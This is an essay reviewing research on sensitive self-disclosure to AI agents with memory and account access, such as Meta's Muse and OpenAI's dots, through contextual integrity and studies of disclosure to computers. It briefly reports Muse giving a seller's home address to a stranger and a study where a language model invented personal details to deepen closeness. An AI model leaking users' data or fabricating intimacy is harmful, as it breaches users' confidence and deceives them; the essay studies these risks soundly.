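# Sensitive self-disclosure to AI agents with memory, data access and the power to act

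## The question, the terms and one worked example

Self-disclosure means telling another party something about oneself that it could not easily learn otherwise. People have disclosed things to machines since the first computer interviews of the 1960s, and in some settings they have told a computer what they kept from other people. For decades the computer did little with the answer except store it. In September 2026 Meta and OpenAI each released a personal AI agent that remembers what its user mentions, reads the accounts its user connects, and acts in the user's name. The question is whether people confide in such agents because of a belief about machines that is no longer true, and which protections would help if they do.

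Information is sensitive when its spread could bring shame, loss or harm, as with an illness, a sexual history, a debt or an offence. The law can define it more narrowly. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits the processing of data that reveal a person's race or ethnic origin, politics, religion or philosophical convictions, or trade union membership. It also prohibits the processing of genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. There are ten exceptions, the first of which is explicit consent. *Special Category Data*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes the categories as "certain types of sensitive personal data", which allows for other types. Debts and criminal offences are not among the categories,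 although either can lead to someone losing a job.

A depressive episode does fall under the list, as data concerning health. Suppose an employee types to an AI system that a depressive episode has made work impossible this week, and asks for help with an email to the manager requesting sick leave. The manager will need the dates and perhaps a doctor's note. The employee would normally decide alone whether the manager also learns of the depression, by choosing what the email says. The employee has mentioned it to the AI system anyway, perhaps because it explains the urgency or because it was easier to type than to say.

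### Four kinds of recipient

What happens to the remark depends on the system that receives it. A computer form has fixed questions and stores the answers in fixed fields. An employer's sick-leave form, for example, has boxes for the first and last day and possibly a menu of reasons. The user can enter the depressive episode only if the form has a place for it, and can usually tell whose form it is and roughly where it will go.

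A chatbot without memory takes free text, so users include their reasons and circumstances with the request. Grantham-Philips explained in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) that these older chatbots respond to specific prompts. The chatbot returns a draft, and the user copies it, deletes whatever the manager should not see, and sends it. The next conversation starts without the earlier one, though the company may still hold the transcript.

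Memory is information about a user that the system keeps and reuses after the conversation in which it arose. For example, a note that the user had a depressive episode in November might affect an answer in March about a job application. A chatbot with memory still cannot write to the manager itself, so the user has to copy the words and send them.

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take steps without a new instruction for each. The agents discussed here also have memory, connectors and action rights. A connector lets an agent read from or write to another service, such as email, a calendar or a bank account. Action rights are permission to do things with outside effects, such as sending a message or accepting an offer. With both, the agent can look up the manager's last message, find the meetings that the absence will affect, write the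 email and send it. The user may or may not see the text before the agent sends it.

Connectors also give the agent information that nobody told it. The mailbox may hold a pharmacy receipt, and the calendar a weekly appointment with a therapist. Neither is self-disclosure, but a system could conclude from the two that the user is in treatment. This is an inferred attribute, meaning a fact about a person that a system works out from other things they said or did. The mailbox also holds other people's confidences. Veronica Rivera, who researches security and privacy at Georgia Tech, pointed out to Grantham-Philips that an agent reading an inbox also reads what friends and family sent, even if they never agreed to it.

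### How an agent runs

The loop is simple enough to follow by hand. For the sick-leave email it would go roughly like this:

1. The user states a goal, and mentions the depressive episode while doing so.
2. Software around the model puts together a text for it. The text contains the request, any relevant notes from memory, the rules the user has set, and a list of tools such as "search mail", "read calendar" and "send mail".
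3. The model produces either a reply to the user or a request to use one of the tools, for instance to search the mailbox for the manager's address.
4. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then works from the longer text and produces the next step.
5. Before a step with outside effects, a check may let the step through, stop it, or put it to the user.
6. When the task is done, the software may write a note to memory. The agent can start again later without a prompt, for example when the manager replies.

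The remark about depression enters the text at the first step and typically stays there through every later step, including the one where the model writes to someone else. A plain loop of this kind doesn't mark the remark as meant only for the agent. To keep it out of the email, the model must judge that it doesn't belong there, the check at step five must catch it, or the user must spot it in the draft.

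Meta's Muse is one example of an AI agent with memory, data access and the power to act. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each Muse runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, a walled-off computer that has a browser and holds the user's data. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and it can act on details that the user mentioned only once. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* lists email, calendar, payments and health apps among the services Muse can access. The user chooses whether Muse may only read email or also send it.

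A second agent on the same machine, Sentinel, handles step five. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse proposes an action and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Sensitive actions need approval, while lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised go ahead. Meta's executives told Axios that people who face a request at every small step start approving by reflex, so they did not require approval for everything. The concern is reasonable, but much then depends on what the user understood when granting a standing permission, as one seller found when Muse gave the seller's home address to a stranger.

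OpenAI's agents, called dots, work similarly. Each runs on a separate cloud computer with a browser and can use more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar, suggests two meals for delivery, and waits for approval before ordering. When a dot does unprompted research in the background, it uses read-only tools. Users can write Custom Rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, and users must always do some tasks themselves, such as changing a password.

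A dot "starts with context from ChatGPT memory", according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. An agent with a mailbox may therefore start with a remark that someone made months earlier to a chatbot that could send nothing to anyone. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and to the European Economic Area, where the GDPR applies. Its examples of everyday use include catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and spotting a scheduling conflict, both "before you ask". To do either, an agent has to go through bills or calendars that the user did not bring up.

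### When a flow of information is wrong

Not every one of these movements of data is a breach of privacy. The user wants the manager to receive an email, and wants the agent to know enough to write it. Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, contextual integrity, can separate the welcome flows from the unwelcome ones. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, with secrecy as only one special case. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) holds that a flow is appropriate when it conforms to the legitimate norms of its social setting, such as health care, work or friendship. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: medical data may properly go to a physician, but giving the same data to a bank's loan officer would violate the patient's expectations.

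Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person whom the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transmission, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Such conditions include consent, "in confidence", "required by law" and "with notice". Nissenbaum insists on specifying all five parameters, because a change in one is easy to overlook when the rest stay the same. Her example is a video camera in a public street. The people on film can no longer see who is watching them, so a condition has changed, even though the camera's defenders reply that any passer-by could see the same people.

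The sick-leave case divides into several flows:

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type of information | Condition of transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request | User | Agent, and the company that runs it | User | Depressive episode, dates | For help with one email |
| The email the user had in mind | Agent, for the user | Manager | User | Dates of absence | As a request for leave |
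| An email that says too much | Agent, for the user | Manager | User | Depressive episode, dates | None that the user set |
| A calendar entry that gives the reason | Agent, for the user | Colleagues who can see the calendar | User | Depressive episode | None that the user set |

The two emails have the same sender, recipient and subject. A rule that checked only whether the agent may write to the manager, or only whether the user had consented to sending an email, would allow both. A rule that banned health information outright would stop the overlong email, but would also stop a user who wants the manager to know from sharing it. Nissenbaum notes that even within medicine, people may judge information about mental disorders more sensitive than information about most other conditions and let fewer parties have it.

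The first row is the hardest to judge. In *Privacy in Context*, a glossary of the theory, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider distinguish three results of comparing a flow with the norms: the flow conforms, it breaches a norm, or no norm covers it. Telling a personal agent about a depressive episode looks like the last case. People have settled expectations about what happens to something they confide to a secretary, a diary or a doctor, and an agent resembles each of these a little. For flows that breach a norm or fall outside the existing ones, the theory calls for evaluating who gains and who loses, which moral and political values are at stake, and what the setting is for. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong parties may lie to doctors or stay away, and then medicine fails at its purpose. Similarly, an agent would be of little help with a sick-leave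 email if people were afraid to confide in it.

The theory's five parameters describe how information moves between parties, but not how a party uses it. This matters for agents, which can use a remark without passing it on, for example by quietly declining an invitation because the user was recently ill. Nissenbaum writes that her colleague Anupam Datta urged her to add use as a further parameter, and that she is increasingly persuaded.

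Researchers have turned the account into tests for AI systems. Sharma and colleagues used ten invented user profiles, averaging 147 personal attributes each, and 49 tasks, such as negotiating with a landlord and corresponding with an employer. GPT-5 labelled whether sharing each attribute was appropriate for each task, answering in the role of people with differing degrees of concern for privacy, so the norms in the test are a model's estimate of what people accept. The test measures completeness, the share of necessary attributes the agent passed on, and leakage, the share of inappropriate ones it revealed anywhere in the conversation. Both measures are needed because an agent that told the employer nothing would have no leakage but would be useless. Other studies define leakage differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

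### The argument

The worry about confiding in agents can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. People tell machines things they would withhold from people.
2. They do so because they believe that nobody is judging them and that the words go no further.
3. Memory, connectors and action rights make that belief false.
4. So some of what people disclose to agents they would have withheld, or given only on conditions, had they known.

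Later sections test each premise, and any of them may fail. The first is a claim about behaviour, and a finding from computer interviews may not apply to a conversation with an agent. The second is a claim about causes, which is harder to establish. It concerns audience belief, meaning what a person believes, while disclosing, about who is watching, judging or will later learn of the disclosure. Beliefs about the immediate and later audience can differ, since someone may feel unjudged by a chatbot while knowing that a company keeps the transcript. Disclosure can also have other causes. Agents perform better the more they know about a user, as Grantham-Philips observed, and a person who mentions the depressive episode simply to get a better email is not relying on any belief about the audience.

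The third premise depends on how companies build their products and how users set them up. Meta states that Muse does not share conversations with its advertising systems, asks before it sends an email, and can "forget" specific things on request. If these measures work as described, the belief that the words go no further could still be largely true. A user who has connected a mailbox and granted permission to send email may also have a fairly accurate idea of what the agent can access and do, and so have less of a false belief to correct.

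The conclusion is about what people would have done, so it depends on whether the second premise is right about why they disclosed more. If users' mistaken beliefs about their audience account for part of the extra disclosure, correcting those beliefs would change only that part. Some users would still say the same things. Others would still disclose but set conditions. The sick-leave user, for example, may well still mention the depressive episode but add that it must stay out of the email, the calendar and the agent's memory. Users like this need an agent that keeps to their conditions, and a warning that leads them to say less would be a poor remedy.

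## Do people tell machines more than they tell people?

The argument's first premise is that people tell machines things they would withhold from people. Researchers have tested this for more than fifty years, mostly by asking some people questions on a computer and others the same questions in person or on paper. If the computer group admits to more drinking, symptoms or offences, and the groups are otherwise alike, the way of asking probably explains the difference.

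*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994. Many of the experiments used psychiatric tests, while others asked about criminal records or just invited consumer complaints. Overall, people disclosed more on the computer, but how much more depended on what the computer replaced.

### Forms, paper and interviewers

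Weisband and Kiesler converted each result into an effect size, d, so that they could compare results from different questionnaires. They subtracted the comparison group's average disclosure from the computer group's and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. A d above zero means that the computer group disclosed more. The average d over the 39 studies, with large studies given more weight, was .33.

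An effect size (d) is easier to understand as the chance that a random person from the computer group disclosed more than a random person from the other group. If disclosure follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the difference between the two people averages d standard deviations and has a spread of √2 standard deviations. The chance is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. It is 50% when d is zero and 59% when d is .33.

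In 15 comparisons with face-to-face interviews, d was .62, which means the bet wins about 67% of the time. In 30 comparisons with paper forms, d was .20, and the bet wins about 56% of the time.

A paper form has no interviewer either, so the comparison with paper shows the effect of the computer itself, while the comparison with interviews also includes the effect of removing the interviewer. Subtracting the paper effect (.20) from the interview effect (.62) suggests that the interviewer's absence accounts for about two thirds of the larger effect. This is a rough estimate, because only six of the studies made both comparisons. Much of the apparent openness towards machines may therefore be reticence towards a human interviewer.

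The effect was also larger for sensitive measures (d = .35) than for the rest (d = .16). Weisband and Kiesler called a measure sensitive if it asked about something that casual acquaintances or colleagues do not normally discuss, such as mental health, drug use or a criminal record. Medical and psychiatric patients showed a larger effect than students or other adults. Weisband and Kiesler had predicted this, reasoning that people whose lives depend on other people's decisions have more to fear from an admission. They added that patients probably also differ in income and computer experience, which could also explain the result.

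There are two reasons to treat the .33 with caution. The studies' results varied far more than chance would explain, and when Weisband and Kiesler removed six outliers, d fell to .21. The effect also shrank over the decades, though not steadily. It was .63 in studies from 1969 to 1982, .28 from 1983 to 1986, .44 from 1987 to 1991, and lower again from 1992 to 1994. The decline remained in analyses limited to sensitive measures or to patients.

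Weisband and Kiesler's data gave little support to their expectation that the effect would shrink as people got used to computers and lost their illusions about them. The effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better, than among other adults (.29 against .16, a difference that could be chance). They also pointed to changes in the forms. Early programs often stopped people from going back to correct an answer, so some of the early disclosure may have been accidental. By the 1990s, a form on a screen looked much like one on paper.

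### Why the later reviews look inconsistent

Later meta-analyses found much smaller effects, or even the opposite effect. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, compared only computer and paper surveys. They collected 460 effect sizes from 48 samples, with 125,672 respondents, on whether people admitted to drug use, particular sexual practices or offences, or to having been a victim of abuse. The ratio of admissions on computer to admissions on paper was 1.19, so if 10 people in 100 admit to something on paper, about 12 in 100 admit to it on a computer. A standard conversion makes this a d of roughly .10, which means that a randomly chosen person answering on a computer would disclose more than one answering on paper about 53% of the time.

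The ratio was highest for sexual behaviour (1.29), followed by alcohol, tobacco and drugs (1.17). For offences (1.14) and victimisation (1.07) it did not differ reliably from 1. Gnambs and Kaspar also ranked 15 behaviours by how often American teenagers left the question blank, relative to how often they answered yes. Heroin use ranked near the top and marijuana use near the bottom. The computer's advantage was larger for higher-ranked behaviours, which agrees with what Weisband and Kiesler found for sensitive measures. The trend over time differed from theirs, however. In the American samples the ratio fell from about 1.25 in the 1990s to 1.08 in 2000, then rose to 1.19 by 2005, so the effect was not simply wearing off as computers became familiar.

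An earlier meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues (1999) found almost no difference between computer and paper questionnaires. Gnambs and Kaspar point out that it covered personality and social desirability (the tendency to present oneself in a good light), but not sensitive behaviours. People have less to hide on a personality scale than in a question about cocaine, so one would expect a smaller effect.

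Gnambs and Kaspar included only anonymous surveys, because previous research indicated that computers make a difference only when nobody can identify the respondent. Their result is therefore hard to apply to an AI agent with access to a mailbox, because the agent has its user's name, address and employer.

They also cite a 2007 review by Tourangeau and Yan, which found that across seven studies, reports of illicit drug use typically rose by a factor of 1.3 when people filled in the questionnaire themselves instead of answering an interviewer. That is more than the 1.17 that Gnambs and Kaspar found for switching from paper to computer.

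*Reflecting on Connecting*, a meta-analysis by Ruppel and colleagues, found that people disclose more face to face than through computers. This doesn't contradict the findings above, because the computers in these studies only carried text or video between people. The meta-analysis did not test whether people disclose more to a form than to a person. The size of the difference it found also depended on how researchers measured disclosure and whether they ran an experiment or a survey.

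| Comparison | What changes for the person disclosing | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer form and face-to-face interview | The interviewer is gone, and there is a computer | More on the computer, d = .62 | Weisband and Kiesler |
| Computer form and paper form | There is a computer | More on the computer, d = .20 | Weisband and Kiesler |
| Anonymous computer survey and anonymous paper survey | There is a computer | More on the computer, ratio 1.19 | Gnambs and Kaspar |
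| Talking to a person through a computer and in the same room | The channel, while the listener stays human | More in the same room | *Reflecting on Connecting* |

The rows are compatible because each covers a different change. Removing the human questioner raises disclosure a good deal, replacing paper with a screen raises it a little, and putting a screen between two people tends to lower it. A chatbot combines the first and third changes, because it removes the human listener and replaces a conversation in a room with typing. The older research alone is not enough to predict whether these two changes together would raise or lower disclosure.

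### What people say they would tell a chatbot

Research on machines that, unlike forms, reply to people began before today's language models, for instance with a virtual interviewer at the University of Southern California. In 2018 Ho, Hancock and Miner had people talk to a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person, and compared the effects of disclosing feelings with those of disclosing facts. Disclosing feelings had equivalent effects with either partner. The experiment measured how disclosure affected people afterwards, not how much they disclosed. Still, if people react to a chatbot much as they do to a person, there is less reason to expect them to confide more in it.

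Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, expected people to be more willing to disclose to a chatbot but found them less willing. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation in which the patient feels cut off from friends and family. The conversation was identical for everyone and ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" One group imagined a doctor asking this face to face. A second group saw the conversation as a phone chat with "Dr. Johnny Doe", and a third as a chat with "MindGuideBot", which was clearly labelled as an AI. Everyone then rated how willing they would be to disclose private information about their mental health.

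Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for the doctor face to face, 4.23 for the doctor by chat and 3.85 for the chatbot. The difference between the face-to-face doctor and the chatbot (d = .59) happens to be almost exactly as large as the effect Weisband and Kiesler found in the opposite direction, with people disclosing more to computers than to interviewers.

Only the two differences from the face-to-face doctor were statistically significant. The difference between the doctor by chat and the chatbot, .37 of a point before rounding, could be due to chance. More than half of the chatbot's deficit was already present with the doctor by chat, which fits what Ruppel and colleagues found. On a scale from 1 to 7, people in the doctor-by-chat group gave an average of 5.12 to the statement that they had chatted with a machine, against 5.92 in the chatbot group. The experiment therefore mostly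 compares an imagined meeting with two screenshots that participants tended to take for chatbot conversations.

Participants in the experiment did not disclose anything. They imagined a consultation about someone else's symptoms, and a person who has heard voices may feel differently about both the doctor and the chatbot. The chatbot group did not report feeling less constrained or less judged than the others, but those reports were also about an imagined consultation.

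In other experiments with imagined scenes, people preferred the machine, and the subject of the conversation seems to explain why. Fast Company's *Why shoppers prefer chatbots for embarrassing purchases* (2025) describes one in which people chose between two online pharmacies, one with a human pharmacist and one with a chatbot. The medicine packages differed only in the name of the complaint. More than 80% of those shopping for diarrhoea medicine preferred the chatbot, compared with 9% of those shopping for hay fever medicine.

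Eric So of MIT, with Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago, studied advisers in finance and other fields. MIT Sloan reports that people consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI advisers, but were more likely to turn to AI when the problem embarrassed them. The researchers call this a tradeoff between competence and judgement. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy gives the example of revealing an embarrassing mistake to a knowledgeable person. In a laboratory experiment on health information during the COVID-19 pandemic, people preferred a chatbot when they were embarrassed but a human when they were angry, according to the University of Kansas' *Study finds people prefer AI chatbots when discussing embarrassing health info*.

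The tradeoff can account for both the pharmacy and clinic results. Someone buying diarrhoea medicine knows what to buy and doesn't need the pharmacist's help, so they lose nothing by avoiding the embarrassment. Someone who may be hearing voices needs a correct diagnosis and perhaps some sympathy. Admitting this is far more sensitive than buying diarrhoea medicine, but withholding it from the doctor would defeat the purpose of the visit. This is an interpretation across separate experiments, and a single study that varied both embarrassment and the need for expertise would test it better.

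People's stated willingness to disclose, even when sincere, may be a poor guide to what they do. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, found that what people share with a chatbot follows different mechanisms from what they intend to share. Trust in the chatbot did not necessarily lead to disclosure. Privacy concerns could reduce disclosure, but less so when the information was highly sensitive, which is when caution would be most useful.

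*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) is a field study of a digital health programme with a diary. Participants reported afterwards that they told the system more than they would normally be comfortable telling other people, including about the death of a relative. One confided things that they "wouldn't want to bother like my friends about". The participants were describing real disclosures about their own lives, but nobody observed what they told their friends, and people may misjudge how open they are in either setting.

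*AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) found few people who were more comfortable with an AI interviewer than with a human one. Its surveys covered personal finances, crime and violence. Nobody in the first survey said they were more comfortable with the AI, and only six people in the second did. Most respondents to a follow-up said they were at least as comfortable with the AI, but that majority includes everyone who had no preference.

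### How much people actually say

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) counted the words students wrote instead of asking how willing they were to disclose. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a trained but non-expert human or an AI system, and told each student which it was. Both interviewers used the same chat window and list of main questions. The students described a time when they needed help with their studies and got it, and a time when they needed help but did not ask. The researchers describe this as the first direct comparison of data quality between AI-led and human-led interviews, which suggests how new this kind of evidence is.

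Students with the AI interviewer wrote 65% more text than those with the human interviewer, an average of 3,244 characters against 1,968. A random student from the AI group would have written more than a random student from the human group 78% of the time. By that measure, the effect is larger than any of Weisband and Kiesler's averages.

The AI interviewer obtained more text because it asked more questions. It needed about 3 seconds to produce a question and the human interviewers needed about 39, so in interviews of similar length the AI asked 31 questions and the humans 14. The students were not more forthcoming with the AI on any given question. Their answers to it were shorter, at 112 characters against 150, although with so few students this difference could be chance. If the AI had asked only 14 questions, answers of that length would have totaled about 1,570 characters, less than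 the human interviewers obtained. The number of questions also depended on the researchers' settings, since seven of the twenty AI interviews stopped at the maximum of 44.

Five of the 20 students with an AI interviewer used a button to skip questions, 22 times in all, while none of the 21 students with a human interviewer used it. Guven and colleagues offer three explanations: refusing a machine may carry less social cost, the students may have treated the AI interview as a survey, or the many follow-up questions may have become repetitive. If the first is right, it complicates the idea that people tell machines more, because not minding what the listener thinks makes it easier to refuse a question as well as to confess.

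The topic was at most mildly embarrassing, and the interviewer ran on a small model with 7 billion parameters, so the experiment cannot show how people talk to a current commercial agent about an illness or a debt.

*Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that kept the number of questions constant. According to *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025), 22 people talked to two identical chatbots with the same script, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called "Sam". The questions were about health, work, social life and personal goals. People wrote more to Sam and felt that they had disclosed more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people told machines more than they tell people.

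Most participants suspected that Sam was also a chatbot, so the name and introduction seem to have worked without fooling them. Laban told Dolan that people in earlier work had also tended to disclose more to a human than to a robot or chatbot at a first meeting. But the sample was only 22 people, the conversations were short, and the questions did not call for anything shameful. People with nothing to hide have no reason to prefer a listener that cannot judge them, and may make more effort for a person.

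A much larger experiment tested AI interviewing where the stakes were high, although the researchers were not looking for secrets. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two, and human recruiters then decided whom to hire. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more of the applicants were still in the job after 30 days. The AI interviews may well have brought out more useful information, but applicants choose what to say in order to get hired, so better results do not mean that they admitted more to the AI.

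### Depth and truth

Longer answers are not necessarily more intimate. In the experiment with Sam and Chatbot D12, people wrote more to Sam but expressed stronger emotions, both positive and negative, to D12. Whether the human label seems to increase disclosure therefore depends on whether disclosure is measured by word count or by emotion. Guven and colleagues had two people rate how specific the students' answers were, from 1 to 5. Answers to human interviewers averaged 3.8 and answers to the AI 3.6. The difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of half a point or more.

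How a chatbot talks may affect the depth of people's disclosures as much as the fact that it is a machine. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) compared conversations with human partners and with language models. According to PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*, the model's messages contained more personal details and more talk of emotions, and people replied in kind. The details were invented, since a language model has no childhood or family. But the model outperformed humans only when people believed it was human. A model can therefore draw out personal material through the same give and take that works between friends, but knowing that it is a machine appears to weaken the bond.

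AI interviewers can look better when compared with a fixed questionnaire than when compared with people. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* reports that an AI interviewer made survey answers considerably deeper and more specific. A good human interviewer would presumably do the same, because the gain comes from follow-up questions. The study also found that participants' views on immigration and tariffs became slightly more polarised after they justified them to the AI.

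Whether people tell machines the truth is harder to establish, because researchers can rarely check. They can check smoking, and Gnambs and Kaspar cite a comparison with biological tests in which surveys had underestimated the share of smokers by up to 9 percentage points. Because people under-report things they are ashamed of, researchers usually assume that when more people admit to drug use on a computer, the higher figure is more accurate. This is reasonable for a whole population, but it does not show that any particular admission is true. Early computer forms that did not let people correct a mistake would also have raised the count.

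When people have something to gain from their answers, feeling less embarrassed may not make them more honest. The software company Causal Map (2026) cites a hiring study by Dukanovic and Krpan in which people tried less hard to look good, but their answers predicted less. It suggests that some respondents may say what they think the algorithm rewards. Similarly, a user who wants an agent to write a persuasive email to a landlord may exaggerate an illness, and the agent has no easy way to tell.

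### When the premise holds

The evidence that people tell machines more than they tell people is strongest when the information is embarrassing, the alternative is a person asking face to face, and the person disclosing does not need that listener's skill or sympathy. Even then, the effect is moderate. At a d of .62, if one person questioned by a human interviewer and one questioned by a computer were picked at random, the person with the human interviewer would still disclose more about one time in three.

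People do not, in general, confide more in machines than in people. The older research suggests that the employee with the depressive episode would probably tell an AI agent more about the absence than they would tell a personnel officer in person. There is no good reason to expect a difference between the agent and a web form that asks for the reason, since neither involves a human interviewer. The employee may well tell a doctor more than they would tell the agent, since a doctor can treat the depression and is bound to keep it confidential.

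An agent differs from all the machines in these comparisons, and some of the differences could increase disclosure while others could reduce it. An agent can ask more questions than a person would have the patience to ask, which would increase how much people reveal even if they answered each one no more candidly. But it also knows who its users are, which removes the anonymity that the survey effect may depend on.

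The experiments also measured answers to questions, or willingness to answer them, whereas users of an agent mostly volunteer information while asking for something else, as the employee did. *Chatbot Confessions*, a 2026 analysis of shared chatbot conversations, found private or sensitive details in 8% of them. It had no human listener for comparison, so it cannot show whether the same people would have told a human assistant the same things. A direct test would give two groups the same errand to delegate, tell one group that a human assistant will carry it out and the other that an AI agent will, and count the details each group volunteers.

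## The belief that no one is judging or passing it on

The argument's second premise gives a cause for the extra disclosure: people believe that nobody is judging them and that the words go no further. Weisband and Kiesler offered a similar explanation for computer forms when they wrote of an illusion of privacy and an impression that answers "disappear" into the computer. Explanations like this run several beliefs together. The employee who mentions a depressive episode to an agent might hold any of four:

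- Nobody is judging me now. No person is reading about the episode as the employee types.
- Nobody knows who I am. A reader could not connect the remark with the employee's name.
- This will not be kept. The remark disappears when the conversation ends.
- This will not be passed on. The manager and colleagues will never hear of it.

People can hold one of these beliefs without the others. A patient expects a doctor to know their name and keep notes, but not to share those notes. Someone who confides in a stranger on a train stays anonymous but may be judged. Few experiments change one belief while holding the other three constant, which is necessary to show that the belief causes disclosure.

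### Who people thought was watching

Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) came closest in *It's Only a Computer*. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist to talk to the University of Southern California's virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen. The interviewer began with small talk, then asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with cheerful questions, such as what the person was most proud of.

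The researchers told some participants that a computer program ran the interviewer. They told the others that a colleague in another room operated her and could see and hear them. Separately, they varied whether the program or a hidden person actually chose her questions and nods. In this 2 × 2 design, some participants in each group were wrong about whether a human was listening.

Afterwards everyone filled in questionnaires. One measured how much they had feared the interviewer's bad opinion, for instance that she would notice their shortcomings. Another measured impression management, the effort to look good, by how much they agreed with statements too flattering to be true of most people. A third measured how usable they found the system.

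| Average score | Told it was a computer | Told it was a person | Really a computer | Really a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a bad opinion | 16.5 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Impression management | 56.3 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 57.7 |
| Usability | 72.5 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 73.9 |

People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear and less impression management. Whether a person or a computer actually ran the interviewer made no reliable difference to either. The automated version made more mistakes, which made it less usable but did not make people more afraid.

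The paper reports a d of .75 for fear, but the effect calculated from its own averages and standard errors is only about .4. At that size, a randomly chosen person who believed a human was operating the system would have had about a 61% chance of being more afraid than one who believed a computer was operating it. The result for impression management was only just statistically significant.

The analysis also left out many people. Gratch and colleagues dropped 21 sessions because the hidden operator had learned what the participant believed, and they dropped everyone who later gave the wrong answer when asked who was in control. That left 154 people, and they excluded nine more sessions in which the system failed. Excluding people who did not believe the story makes sense in a test of belief, but those people may differ from the ones who did believe it, so the two groups were no longer quite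 random.

Fear of disclosing also differs from disclosing. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* describes a journal version of the research in which outside observers rated how willing people were to disclose. Participants who believed they were talking to a computer were rated more willing, and their faces showed more sadness. One participant in the other group complained about the people listening next door, saying, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

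Both groups heard that the system would preserve their anonymity, so the experiment mainly varied whether people believed someone was judging them at the time. It did not test whether they expected the researchers to keep the recordings or show them to others. Gratch and colleagues describe an older survey technique that separates present from later judgement more clearly. The interviewer asks a question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet that goes into a sealed envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will eventually open the envelope.

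### A face on the screen

Believing that no person is present may not be enough to stop people feeling watched. Lind and colleagues (2013), in *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?*, compared four ways of asking 235 people the same questions. One was a human interviewer in the room, one was a recorded voice with no picture, and two were animated interviewers, one with more facial movement than the other. All four used the same person's voice.

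On most of the questions Lind and colleagues compared, people disclosed more to the voice-only system than to either animated face or the human interviewer. The animated interviewers were also computers, with nobody behind them to judge the answers, and the researchers concluded that the voice-only system's advantage came largely from the absence of a face. They also found some evidence that people's comfort during the interview explained the differences.

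The comparison covered only the ten questions on which the voice-only system and the human interviewer had already received different answers, usually with more disclosure to the voice-only system. Choosing questions this way tends to exaggerate the voice-only system's lead, because some of it will have been luck. If the result holds, part of what the second premise calls a belief is closer to a reflex. A face can make people hold back even when they know it is a drawing, and reminding them that nobody is there would presumably not help much.

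### Soldiers and their records

US service members have a concrete reason to worry about who sees their answers to health questions. The health questionnaire they fill in after deployment becomes part of their military record, and signs of a mental health condition can affect later postings and security clearances. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) asked 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan about three symptoms of post-traumatic stress: unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard.

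The soldiers answered on the official form, on an anonymous version on a computer, and aloud to a virtual interviewer. The 24 with complete results reported an average of .25 symptoms out of three on the official form, .33 on the anonymous form and .79 to the interviewer. The difference between the two forms could easily be due to chance, but the differences between the interviewer and each form were statistically significant.

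If these soldiers had been hiding symptoms out of fear for their careers, they should have reported more on the anonymous form. But the experiment had only 24 people, so it could have missed a sizeable effect. Lucas and colleagues cite a much larger 2011 study by Warner and colleagues, in which soldiers reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms anonymously as on the official form. However, that study compared soldiers who had volunteered for the anonymous form with the whole group, and the volunteers may have had more symptoms to report.

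Even if the anonymous form had a clear advantage, the result would not separate the effects of the two beliefs. Whoever reads an unnamed answer cannot hold it against the soldier, and the answer cannot reach the soldier's record either. A cleaner test would keep the name on the form and change only where the form goes.

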